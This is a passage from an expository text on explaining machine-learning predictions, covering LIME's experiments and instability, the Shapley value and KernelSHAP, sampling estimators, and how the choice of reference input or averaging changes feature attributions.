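Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative, and restricted each model to at most ten words per review so that they knew which words it used. LIME, which could also name ten words, found more than 90% of these words on average, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A simpler method, which repeatedly removes the most influential word until the prediction changes, did much worse on decision trees, where removing one word often has no effect. The experiment tested only which words LIME selects, and the symptom example shows that a method can select the right features and still give them the wrong sign.

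The next experiment simulated a user who had to choose between two random forests. The data included ten artificial words that were linked to one class in the training and validation sets but not in the test set. Each pair of forests had nearly the same validation accuracy, but their test accuracy differed by at least five percentage points. The simulated user distrusted any artificial word that appeared in an explanation and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on such words. Across 800 runs, this user picked the better forest more often with LIME than with the word-removal method.

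Human participants made a similar choice between two classifiers that sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The first had learned from the raw posts and relied on words that happened to correlate with the topic, such as the header word "Posting", which occurs in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them about atheism. The second had learned from posts with many such words removed.

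| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on religious and atheist websites |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on raw posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by test accuracy would pick the classifier that does worse on new material. In each version of the experiment, 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at explanations of six posts, each showing up to six words. They were good at identifying the better classifier with both methods, though they did better with LIME than with word removal. Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing the influential words, whichever method finds them. In a follow-up, workers with no training in machine learning improved the worse classifier by deleting words that seemed irrelevant. Each spent about 3.6 minutes per round, and after three rounds the retrained classifiers did much better on the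 websites.

In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of which were correct. The two errors were a husky in snow labelled a wolf and a wolf without snow labelled a husky. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts that led to each prediction.

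| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

All the students had taken a graduate course in machine learning. There was no control group, so some of the change may come from looking at the same ten pictures twice. Still, 13 more students mentioned the snow, and the researchers knew this was the right diagnosis because of how they had built the classifier.

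### Why the scores are unstable

Two runs of LIME on the same prediction can give different explanations. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest to classify breast tumours from 30 measurements, then ran LIME 100 times on one prediction. Each run used 1,000 samples and selected five features, but only three features appeared consistently.

LIME's scores vary between runs partly because of sampling. An image with 50 segments has about 10¹⁵ altered versions, and each run uses a different small random sample of them. Lasso amplifies this variation because at each step it adds the feature that correlates best with the remaining error. If two features are nearly tied, the random sample determines which enters first, and this affects the later choices. According to Stadler and colleagues, a feature can have a positive score in one run and a negative score in the next.

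The noise disappears as the number of samples grows, but it is hard to tell from theory how many are enough. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the scores settle once the number of samples exceeds a bound proportional to d⁷ × exp(4/σ²), where d is the number of segments. For 100 segments and the default width of 0.25, this is more than 10⁴¹. The number actually needed is surely much smaller and varies from model to model. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Over 50 runs, LIME consistently selected the same features, including race and age, for two defendants rated high-risk.

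Drawing more samples cannot fix a badly chosen kernel width. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives the values that LIME's scores for tabular data converge to as the number of samples grows, assuming a linear model, normally distributed data and a kernel based on Euclidean distance. Each score is proportional to the model's coefficient for that feature, so features that the model ignores get a score close to 0. But the factor of proportionality differs between features and depends on the kernel width. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, the scores at one input were about 11.4 and −4.1 with a width of 1, although the two coefficients are equal in size. With a width of 0.53, the second score was 0.

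This can happen because LIME records only whether a sample's x₂ lies in the same bin as the input's x₂. For a linear model, the score therefore depends on the difference between the weighted average of x₂ inside the bin and the average outside it. The weighted samples are centred between the input and the mean of the training data, at a point determined by the width. If that point is at the middle of the bin, the two averages are equal and the score is 0, however large the model's coefficient. The paper also shows that the surrogate's prediction at the input generally differs from the model's, even though the model is linear.

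Later work extended this analysis to other data and models. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) both derive formulas for LIME's scores when the number of samples is large. The text paper finds the explanations meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees. The tabular paper confirms that the default method for tables ignores features that a linear model does not use, but finds that it can produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the input space into boxes, as decision trees do.

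LIME's explanation also depends on the region from which it draws its samples. Zhang and colleagues generated data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide them into six regions, with a different set of three features determining the class in each. They trained a random forest on the data and explained one prediction from each region. In several regions, LIME mostly selected the features that separate the regions from one another. When they drew the samples for one of these points from a range ten times narrower, LIME found the three features that determined the class there. Either explanation may be useful, depending on whether the reader wants to know what separates the regions or what determines the class within one.

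A narrower neighbourhood also makes the noise worse. *OptiLIME* (2020) showed on a toy dataset that widening the kernel makes repeated runs agree more closely but worsens the linear model's fit. The paper searches for a width that balances the two, which requires running LIME many times.

For images, the scores also depend on the segmentation. If all the pixels in Garreau and Mardaoui's detector lie in one segment, that segment scores about 1. If a finer segmentation spreads them over four segments, each scores about 1/8. The replacement colour matters too. Painting an almost uniform segment in its average colour hardly alters the image, so the segment scores close to 0 even if the model relies on it.

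### Stabilised versions

S-LIME, by Zhou and colleagues, addresses sampling noise by testing at each Lasso step whether the best feature's lead over the runner-up is large enough for it to remain ahead on a fresh set of samples. If not, the method estimates how many samples would be enough, draws them and starts again. This number grows with the inverse square of the lead, so halving the lead quadruples the number required. If two features are exactly tied, no number is enough, and the method stops at a preset maximum.

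They measured stability across 20 runs by dividing the number of features two runs share by the number that at least one of them selects. Besides the tumour classifier, they tested a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from 600 features, which are 25 measurements at each of 24 time points.

| Features compared | Tumours, LIME | Tumours, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
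| First | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| First two | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| First three | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| First four | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| First five | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.0 |

The sepsis columns describe one patient, and the results for a second were similar. LIME used 1,000 samples per run, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the tumours and up to 100,000 for sepsis, so a sepsis explanation could require 100 times as many queries. S-LIME makes the runs agree for a given kernel width but does not help choose the width. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear model with a few features may approximate a recurrent network poorly, in which case all the runs would agree on a poor explanation.

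Deterministic LIME replaces random samples with real training examples from the same cluster as the input. Zhou and colleagues point out that this requires access to the training data, and that there may be too few examples near the input.

Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, attribute the instability of image explanations to tiny sample weights. In their version of the kernel, D² is the number of removed segments and σ is 0.25, so each removal multiplies the weight by exp(−16), about one ten-millionth. With 20 segments, a typical sample is missing half of them and has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. The ridge regression penalty therefore outweighs the data and pushes all the scores towards 0. In tests on 100 ImageNet photographs, the overlap between the top 20 segments in different runs was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples.

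This diagnosis depends on how the software measures distance. With the cosine distance that Garreau and Mardaoui describe as the default, a sample with half its segments removed has a weight of 0.50, and the penalty hardly matters.

*GLIME* drops the weights and keeps each segment with probability p = 1/(1 + a), as in the symptom example. The scores converge to the same values as LIME's as the number of samples grows, and Tan and colleagues report stable explanations with only 200 to 400 samples. At a width of 0.25, however, this formula removes a given segment only about once in nine million draws. A few hundred samples would almost certainly all be copies of the original photograph, so a stable ranking based on them would be meaningless. The comparison is more informative at larger widths, where GLIME still needed fewer samples than LIME to reach the same stability.

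A second version of the method adds random noise to the image instead of removing segments, so it needs no replacement colour. As the noise shrinks, the scores approach the plain gradient.

Stadler and colleagues instead try to reduce the number of queries LIME makes to the model. Many of LIME's random samples are so far from the input that their weights are close to 0, so they barely affect the fit. Stadler and colleagues use the statistical theory of experimental design to choose samples that determine the coefficients most precisely, and so need far fewer queries.

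*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 40 variants of LIME, including several that change the segmentation. It is hard to tell which works best, because many of the papers compare their variant only with the original LIME, and Knab, Marton and colleagues found public code for only about half of the variants.

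## SHAP: averaging a feature's contribution over all orderings

The user chooses LIME's kernel width, and in the symptom example that choice determines whether the scores are positive or negative. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses the Shapley value, which has no such setting and depends only on the model's output for each set of present features.

### From orderings to the Shapley value

Start with no features present and add them one at a time. Each new feature changes the model's output, and the changes add up to v(all) − v(none), because each step starts from the output of the step before. The changes are therefore a complete attribution, but they depend on the order. The symptom example has two orders:

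| Order | Fever adds | Cough adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Cough, then fever | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If fever comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 5. If it comes second, it lowers the score from 5 to 2. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders, so fever gets (5 − 3)/2 = 1, as does cough.

With n features there are n! orders. Many of them give feature i the same contribution, since the output depends on which features are already present and not on how they arrived. Suppose the features in the set S come before i. If S has |S| members, they can arrive in |S|! orders, and the other n − |S| − 1 features can follow i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Grouping the orders in this way gives the usual formula:

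φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and S ∪ {i} is S with i added. With three features, i's contribution has weight 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each S that contains just one of the other features, and 1/3 when S contains both. In general, the weights of all sets S of a given size add up to 1/n.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) lists an equivalent definition that connects the Shapley value to LIME. One picks a probability p at random between 0 and 1, includes each of the other features with probability p, and records how much feature i adds. The average over many repetitions is the Shapley value. Fever adds 5 without cough and −3 with it, so for a given p it adds 5 − 8p on average. This equals LIME's score for fever when p is set by the kernel width. LIME's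 p is always at least 0.5 because its kernel gives more weight to inputs close to the original. The Shapley value averages over every p from 0 to 1, which gives 1.

Integrated Gradients gives the same scores here because it averages the same expression. The two methods agree for any model whose output changes linearly with each feature when the others are fixed. For other models they can differ, because the Shapley value uses only outputs where each feature is fully present or fully absent. Adding 6ab(1 − a) to the symptom function changed the Integrated Gradients scores, but it leaves the Shapley values at 1 and 1.

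### The SHAP theorem

Lundberg and Lee argue for the Shapley value by stating what an explanation should satisfy. They consider explanations of the form

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. Six existing methods produce explanations of this form: LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and three earlier methods based on the Shapley value. The paper then sets out three properties:

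- Local accuracy: with every feature of the input present, g must equal the model's output f(x).
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input, such as a word that doesn't occur in the sentence, must get a score of 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall.

Suppose a new version of the sickness score gives 3 instead of 2 to a patient with both symptoms. Fever alone still adds 5, but fever after cough now adds −2 instead of −3. Since fever's contribution rises in one ordering and stays the same in the other, consistency requires that its attribution not fall. Its Shapley value rises from 1 to 1.5.

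The theorem shows that, for a fixed value function, the Shapley values are the only scores with all three properties. All six methods satisfy missingness, so any method whose scores differ from the Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. The proof relies on a 1985 result by the economist Peyton Young.

However, the theorem as stated omits symmetry, a condition that Young's result assumes. Symmetry requires that two features which contribute equally to every set get equal scores. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) includes this condition, but the 2017 paper drops it as redundant. A method that always adds fever first, giving fever 5 and cough −3, satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, so symmetry is still needed to rule it out.

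Shapley values also depend on the value function, which the model alone does not determine. Most models need a value for every input, so someone must decide what to put in place of an absent feature, and different choices can give different Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the features in S, and usually approximate it by treating the absent features as independent of the present ones.

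### The 2017 user studies

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people divide credit as the Shapley value does. One study, with 30 people, used the symptom example. In the other, 52 people read about three men who shared a prize of one dollar for each question the top scorer got right. The men got five, four and zero questions right, so they had 5 dollars to divide.

The Shapley value gives the first man 3 dollars, because he adds 5 if he comes before the second man and 1 if he comes after him. The second man adds 4 or 0, so he gets 2 dollars, and the third gets nothing. Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

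The symptom study is weak evidence for the Shapley value in particular. Fever and cough play identical roles, and participants had to divide exactly 2 between them, so any method that is complete and treats the symptoms equally, including Integrated Gradients, gives each a score of 1. The study is evidence against methods whose scores have the wrong total, but it cannot test how the Shapley value weights different orders.

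The study of the three men is more informative, because other complete methods give different answers. With a reference input of zero correct answers for everyone, Integrated Gradients gives all 5 dollars to the first man, since his score is the highest at every point on the path. But Lundberg and Lee published only the most common answer in each study, so we don't know how many participants disagreed with it.

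Both studies assume that a good explanation matches the one people give when they understand the model. This is reasonable for a rule that fits in one sentence, but nobody understands a deep network in this way, so agreement on simple rules is weak evidence that SHAP explains a network faithfully. The participants also knew what an absent symptom or a score of zero meant, whereas for a network someone has to choose what counts as an absent feature.

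### KernelSHAP

Computing the Shapley value from its formula requires the difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every feature and every set. KernelSHAP instead obtains all the scores at once from a linear regression like LIME's. It minimises

Σ π(S) × (v(S) − φ₀ − Σ φᵢ)²

where the inner sum runs over the features in S. The weight π(S) is the Shapley kernel:

π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

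Here C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of the same size as S. With ten features, a set of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, and a set of five has a weight of 0.0014.

If S is empty or contains every feature, the denominator is 0 and the weight is infinite, so the regression must fit these two outputs exactly. Instead of using infinite weights, the software requires φ₀ to equal v(none) and the scores to add up to v(all) − v(none).

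In the symptom example, φ₀ is 0 and the only other sets are fever alone and cough alone, which have equal weights. Writing u for the score of fever and w for the score of cough, KernelSHAP minimises

(u − 5)² + (w − 5)² subject to u + w = 2

Substituting w = 2 − u turns the second term into (u + 3)². The best u therefore minimizes the sum of its squared distances to 5 and −3, so it is their mean, 1. Least squares thus averages the two contributions of fever from the table of orders, 5 and −3.

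With more features, the proof compares the scores of two features i and j. Setting the derivatives to zero under the constraint gives

φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})]

where the sum runs over the sets that contain neither feature. Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the formula for i gives the same expression. The regression scores and the Shapley values thus have the same differences and the same total, so they must be identical. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, credit the theorem to Charnes and others in 1988. Lundberg and Lee noticed the parallel while preparing their own paper.

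KernelSHAP keeps LIME's present-or-absent features, its altered inputs and its squared error. It changes the following:

| | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of an altered input | Falls as more features are removed | Highest when almost none or almost all features are present |
| Output with no features | Has little or no special influence | Fitted exactly |
| Output for the original input | Has the largest weight, but the fit may miss it | Fitted exactly |
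| Penalty or feature selection | Lasso or ridge regression | None |
| Score of each symptom | From 1 to −3, depending on the width | 1 |

Because KernelSHAP's linear model must match the outputs at the baseline and the input exactly, it can fit poorly in between. For a patient with only one symptom, it predicts 1, while the true score is 5. Its coefficients divide up the difference between the baseline and input outputs, and do not describe how the original model behaves close to the input.

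The choice of kernel can change an explanation substantially. In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee explained a ten-feature decision tree with both the Shapley kernel and LIME's exponential kernel, and some effects had opposite signs under the two kernels. They also found that KernelSHAP needed fewer model evaluations than averaging over random orders. In these tests they added a lasso penalty to reduce noise, which the exact method does not include.

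### Estimating the values by sampling

Exact calculation requires the model's output for all 2ⁿ sets of features, about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact calculation is NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for every model is unlikely to exist. For decision trees and their ensembles, TreeSHAP computes exact values in polynomial time for one particular value function. For other models, researchers enumerate the sets when there are few features and sample them otherwise. *MotionBench-XAI* (2026), a benchmark of Shapley explanations, enumerates all sets for up to 12 features and uses sampled kernel regression for more.

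Permutation sampling is the simplest estimator. It draws a random order, adds the features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the model's output. With n features, one order takes n + 1 model evaluations and gives one contribution for every feature. Each feature's average contribution converges to its Shapley value, but halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

A completeness gap can reveal numerical error in Integrated Gradients, but not this sampling error. Permutation sampling gives the correct total after a single ordering, even if the individual scores are 5 and −3 instead of 1 and 1. KernelSHAP has the same problem because it enforces the total as a constraint. Users have to repeat the estimate or calculate its variance to judge its accuracy.

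Pairing each sampled set with its complement, the set of the other features, makes KernelSHAP much more accurate. According to *shapr* (2025), Olsen and Jullum found in experiments that pairing, together with corrected weights, matched the accuracy of standard KernelSHAP with 5% to 50% as many sets.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues explain why pairing helps. They split the value function into an odd part, half the difference between v(S) and the value of the complement, and an even part, half their sum:

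| Present | v | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Fever | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Cough | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the odd part, each symptom adds 1 whether it comes first or second. In the even part, it adds 4 if it comes first and −4 if it comes second, which averages to 0. For any model, the even part contributes nothing to the Shapley values, and paired sampling separates it from the odd part in the regression. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) extends KernelSHAP from a linear function to polynomials. It proves that KernelSHAP with paired samples gives exactly the same estimates as fitting a polynomial with a term for every pair of features, without having to fit those terms.

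Most of the best recent estimators fit a more flexible model to the sampled outputs and compute that model's Shapley values. RegressionMSR, from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025), fits decision trees, then uses the same samples to estimate and correct the trees' remaining error. Across eight datasets, the method's error was up to 11 times lower than permutation sampling's and up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) confirms that such a correction helps with single features.

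Without a correction, the estimate can only be as accurate as the fitted model. In *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*, Heidari, Li and Rabusseau (2026) fit a factorised polynomial whose exact Shapley values take little compute. They prove that if the polynomial's output is within ε of the original model's for every set of features, each Shapley value is within 2ε of the correct one.

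OddSHAP, the method of Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, uses trees to find the most important terms of the odd part and fits only those. They compared it with other estimators using about 100 model evaluations per feature. The table gives each method's mean squared error as a multiple of OddSHAP's, so values above 1 mean a larger error than OddSHAP's.

| Model explained | Features | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR |
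|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, film reviews | 14 | 13 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Vision transformer, photographs | 16 | 9 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Boosted trees, cancer data | 30 | 26 | 7.6 | 71 |
| Boosted trees, crime data | 101 | 21 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

LeverageSHAP is a version of KernelSHAP that samples every set size equally often. OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight models in the comparison, but RegressionMSR did slightly better on the two deep networks.

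The same experiment included a rival method that simplifies the problem by assuming that no group of five or more features has a joint effect of its own. Its error was less than a sixth of OddSHAP's on the cancer model, but 35 to 41 times OddSHAP's on the two deep networks. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues conclude that large groups of features matter in deep networks but hardly at all in tree models.

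All these methods fix their sampling scheme before evaluating the model. *ShaplEIG* (2026) instead chooses each set of features based on the results so far. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, and evaluates the set that should most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. This requires few model evaluations but a lot of other computation, up to 23 hours for 2,048 evaluations.

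In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) made this approach 233 to 1,634 times faster, partly by modelling only the odd part. They tested it on 15 problems with 13 to 111 features. On the 14 problems that allowed every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, it had the lowest average error at each budget, and it sometimes needed about half as many evaluations as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. Other estimators did better on several problems with at most 20 features, including one with a language model.

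Choosing the sets still takes up to about 15 minutes for 8,192 evaluations on the larger problems. ShapleyOG is therefore the better choice when one evaluation takes 0.1 seconds or more. At 0.01 seconds per evaluation, OddSHAP reaches the same accuracy sooner.

Someone who needs explanations for many predictions can instead train a second network to output the scores directly. Chen and colleagues describe FastSHAP, which trains such a network on KernelSHAP's regression problem. Each explanation then takes a single pass, but its accuracy depends on how well the second network has learned.

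### DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP

Two other methods need fewer model evaluations because they use a neural network's internal structure or derivatives. Both have SHAP in their names, but neither generally converges to the Shapley values.

DeepSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, works backwards through the network like DeepLIFT. For each simple component, it computes the exact Shapley value of each input and divides it by the change in that input to get a multiplier. It then chains the multipliers. For a ReLU, which has one input, the multiplier is the same as under DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. For a unit that takes the maximum of several inputs, DeepSHAP divides the credit as in the example of the three men. To represent absent features by a range of typical values, it can repeat the calculation for many reference inputs and average the results.

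The method is exact for linear networks, but in general, multiplying the Shapley values of a network's parts does not give the Shapley values of the whole network. The two equivalent networks that received different DeepLIFT scores are an example. For the input (3, 1) and the reference input (0, 0), both networks output 0 with neither feature, 2 with x₁ alone, 0 with x₂ alone and 1 with both. The Shapley values are therefore 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂. DeepSHAP gives the same scores as DeepLIFT, so it is correct for only one of the two networks.

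GradientSHAP averages derivatives. It picks a random reference input x' and a random point on the straight line from x' to x, then multiplies each derivative at that point by xᵢ − x'ᵢ. The average over many draws estimates a quantity called expected gradients:

φᵢ = E[(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∂f(x' + t(x − x'))/∂xᵢ]

where E is the average over the reference inputs and over t between 0 and 1. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) presents expected gradients as an extension of Integrated Gradients that is also complete. The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output at the reference inputs. As *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out, with a single reference input GradientSHAP is simply a random estimate of Integrated Gradients.

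GradientSHAP therefore approximates the Aumann–Shapley value, not the Shapley value of features that are either present or absent. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) also calls expected gradients the Aumann–Shapley value. In the symptom example the two values are equal, so the draws average to 1 for each symptom. In the example of the three men, with zero correct answers as the reference, every draw gives all 5 dollars to the first man, so more draws would not bring the result closer to the Shapley values of 3, 2 and 0.

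## What it means for a feature to be absent

Computing v(S), the model's output with only the features in S present, requires something in place of the absent ones. There are three main choices:

- **Fixed reference input.** Each absent feature takes its value from x', so v(S) = f(x_S, x'_rest), where x_S stands for the features we keep and "rest" for all the others.
- **Marginal average.** The absent features take their values from the rows of a dataset, whatever the values of the features we keep. The value function is the average output, v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
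- **Conditional average.** The absent features take only values that occur together with the ones we keep, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Suppose a model uses height and weight, and we want to remove a very tall man's weight. A fixed reference replaces it with some standard weight. The marginal average replaces it with the weight of each person in the dataset in turn, including children. The conditional average uses only the weights of people as tall as he is. If the features are independent, the two averages are the same.

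| Method | What replaces an absent feature by default |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Its value in one fixed reference input |
| LIME for images | A fixed colour, such as the segment's average |
| LIME for tables | A random value from a different bin |
| KernelSHAP | Values from a dataset (marginal) |
| TreeSHAP, recent releases | Values from a dataset (marginal) |
| DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP | Values from several reference inputs, with the results averaged |

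An older TreeSHAP option follows both branches wherever a tree splits on an absent feature and weights each branch by the share of training data that went down it. This roughly approximates the conditional average. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases default to the marginal average instead.

Researchers disagree about which average is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal version as dominant, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, calls the conditional version standard.

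### Explaining by removing

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 methods, including LIME and SHAP, differ only in how they remove features, what they measure afterwards, and how they turn the measurements into an explanation. They may measure one prediction, the error of one prediction, or the error over a whole dataset. They may then produce the explanation by, for instance, removing one feature at a time, fitting a linear model or computing Shapley values.

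These choices are independent, so researchers can combine them freely. Occlusion, an early method for images, removes one feature or patch at a time by setting it to zero, and measures the prediction. Replacing this one-at-a-time removal with Shapley values gives SHAP with a reference input of zeros. Covert and colleagues built and compared more than 60 new methods in this way.

One definition requires a removal technique to meet two conditions. It must return the model's ordinary output when every feature is present, and a feature's original value must have no effect once the feature is removed. Blurring part of an image fails the second condition because the blurred patch still depends on the original pixels. A mountain, for example, remains recognisable after blurring hides its fine detail. LIME for tables also fails the second condition because it picks the replacement from any bin except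 the original one, so the replacement depends on the original value.

### How the choice can reverse a sign

In the symptom example, the reference so far has been a patient with no symptoms. Other reference patients give the following Shapley values for the patient with both symptoms:

| Reference patient | Score of the reference | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No symptoms | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fever only | 5 | 0 | −3 |
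| Cough only | 5 | −3 | 0 |
| Both symptoms | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Our patient differs from someone who has only a fever by also having a cough, which lowers the score from 5 to 2. Cough therefore gets an attribution of −3 and fever gets 0.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe a version that draws the reference input at random and averages the resulting scores. This gives the same result as the marginal average. Suppose each symptom is present in the reference patient with probability q, independently of the other. The reference has no symptoms with probability (1 − q)², and only a cough with probability q(1 − q). The score for fever is therefore

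(1 − q)² × 1 + q(1 − q) × (−3) = (1 − q)(1 − 4q)

and cough gets the same. If symptoms are unknown in the reference population (q = 0), each scores 1. At q = 0.5 each scores −0.5. The model and the patient are the same in both cases, but at q = 0.5 the average score in the population is 3, so the patient's score of 2 is now below average.

At q = 0.25, the population average is 2 and both symptoms score 0, although the model uses both. A score of 0 therefore does not show that the model ignores a feature. *Null importance* (2026) argues more generally that the meaning of a zero Shapley value depends entirely on the value function.

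### Choosing a reference input

For tabular data, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a neutral reference rarely exists, and that zero, the mean and the median can give quite different attributions. Zeros are common, but *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) points out that if features record whether something is present, a reference of zeros gives anything absent a score of 0. An explanation of a flu diagnosis could then never count the absence of fatigue as evidence against flu.

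A reference of zeros also makes the scores depend on arbitrary coding. If a table codes women as 0 and men as 1, gender gets a score of 0 for every woman. If the codes are swapped, it gets a score of 0 for every man instead. Chen and colleagues show that using the mean as the reference avoids this problem in a linear model.

Images raise similar difficulties:

- **Black.** Every black pixel gets a score of 0, so Integrated Gradients cannot credit the fur of a black dog, however much the classifier relies on it.
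- **The mean of many images.** This moves the blind spot to pixels that already have the average colour. The mean is usually a grey haze unlike any photograph.
- **A blurred copy.** The colours stay close to the original, but large shapes survive, so the reference may still contain evidence for the class.
- **A sampled photograph.** The reference is a real image, but the scores then depend on which photograph we happened to draw.

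Another option is to replace the absent features with plausible content from a generative model. According to Covert and colleagues, Agarwal and Nguyen tried this with LIME and two other methods in 2019 and found improvements on many measures.

For text, the usual references replace a word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network. An embedding of zeros is simple, but it may not correspond to any word, and the network may never have seen it in training. A mask token is a special symbol that some language models, such as BERT, learned to treat as a hidden word. It is a more natural choice for these models, though a model later trained as a classifier on only complete sentences may handle the token less predictably. Models that generate text from left to right usually have no mask token. Another option is to delete the word, but this shifts all the later words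 and can leave an ungrammatical sentence.

Whether a model treats a replacement value as a missing feature depends on how it was trained. Covert and colleagues prove that if a model is trained with features randomly replaced by zeros, and learns this task perfectly, its output for such an input equals the conditional average given the remaining features. A model trained without this replacement may treat a zero as an ordinary value.

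Expected gradients avoid relying on a single reference by averaging Integrated Gradients over many references, usually training examples. A black pixel can now receive credit, because most of the references have a different colour there. In the symptom example, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give the same scores for each of the four reference patients, so expected gradients also give each symptom a score of (1 − q)(1 − 4q).

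Averaging can obscure the results of the individual comparisons. At q = 0.5, fever's score of −0.5 is the average of 1, 0, −3 and 0. A doctor who wants to know why this patient differs from a healthy one needs only the first comparison, which gives fever a score of 1.

The choice of reference can matter more than the choice between Shapley values and Integrated Gradients. In *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) prove that the two methods still agree if we add any smooth function of a single feature to a function like the symptom score. They disagree on x₁x₂². For a change from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each feature, while Integrated Gradients assigns 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂. The differences were modest in neural networks trained on two simulated datasets. By contrast, changing the reference patient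 in the symptom example moves the score of cough from 1 to −3.

### Fidelity to the model or to the data

The choice between the marginal and conditional averages has caused more argument. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a simple test. The model is f = x₁, and the data contain a second feature, x₂, that always equals x₁. Both are 0 in half the cases and 1 in the other half, so the average output is 0.5.

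For the input (1, 1), the model's output is 1. With the marginal average, knowing x₂ doesn't change the expected output, so x₁ scores 0.5 and x₂ scores 0. With the conditional average, if x₂ is 1, then x₁ must be 1 too. Whichever feature is added first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 0.25, even though the model never uses x₂.

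We can extend the test to two other models that give the same output on all the data:

| Model | Marginal scores of x₁ and x₂ | Conditional scores of x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The marginal scores show which feature each model uses, but the conditional scores cannot, because they depend only on the model's output for inputs that actually occur. If x₁ were a person's race and x₂ their postcode, an auditor might want to know which one the model used.

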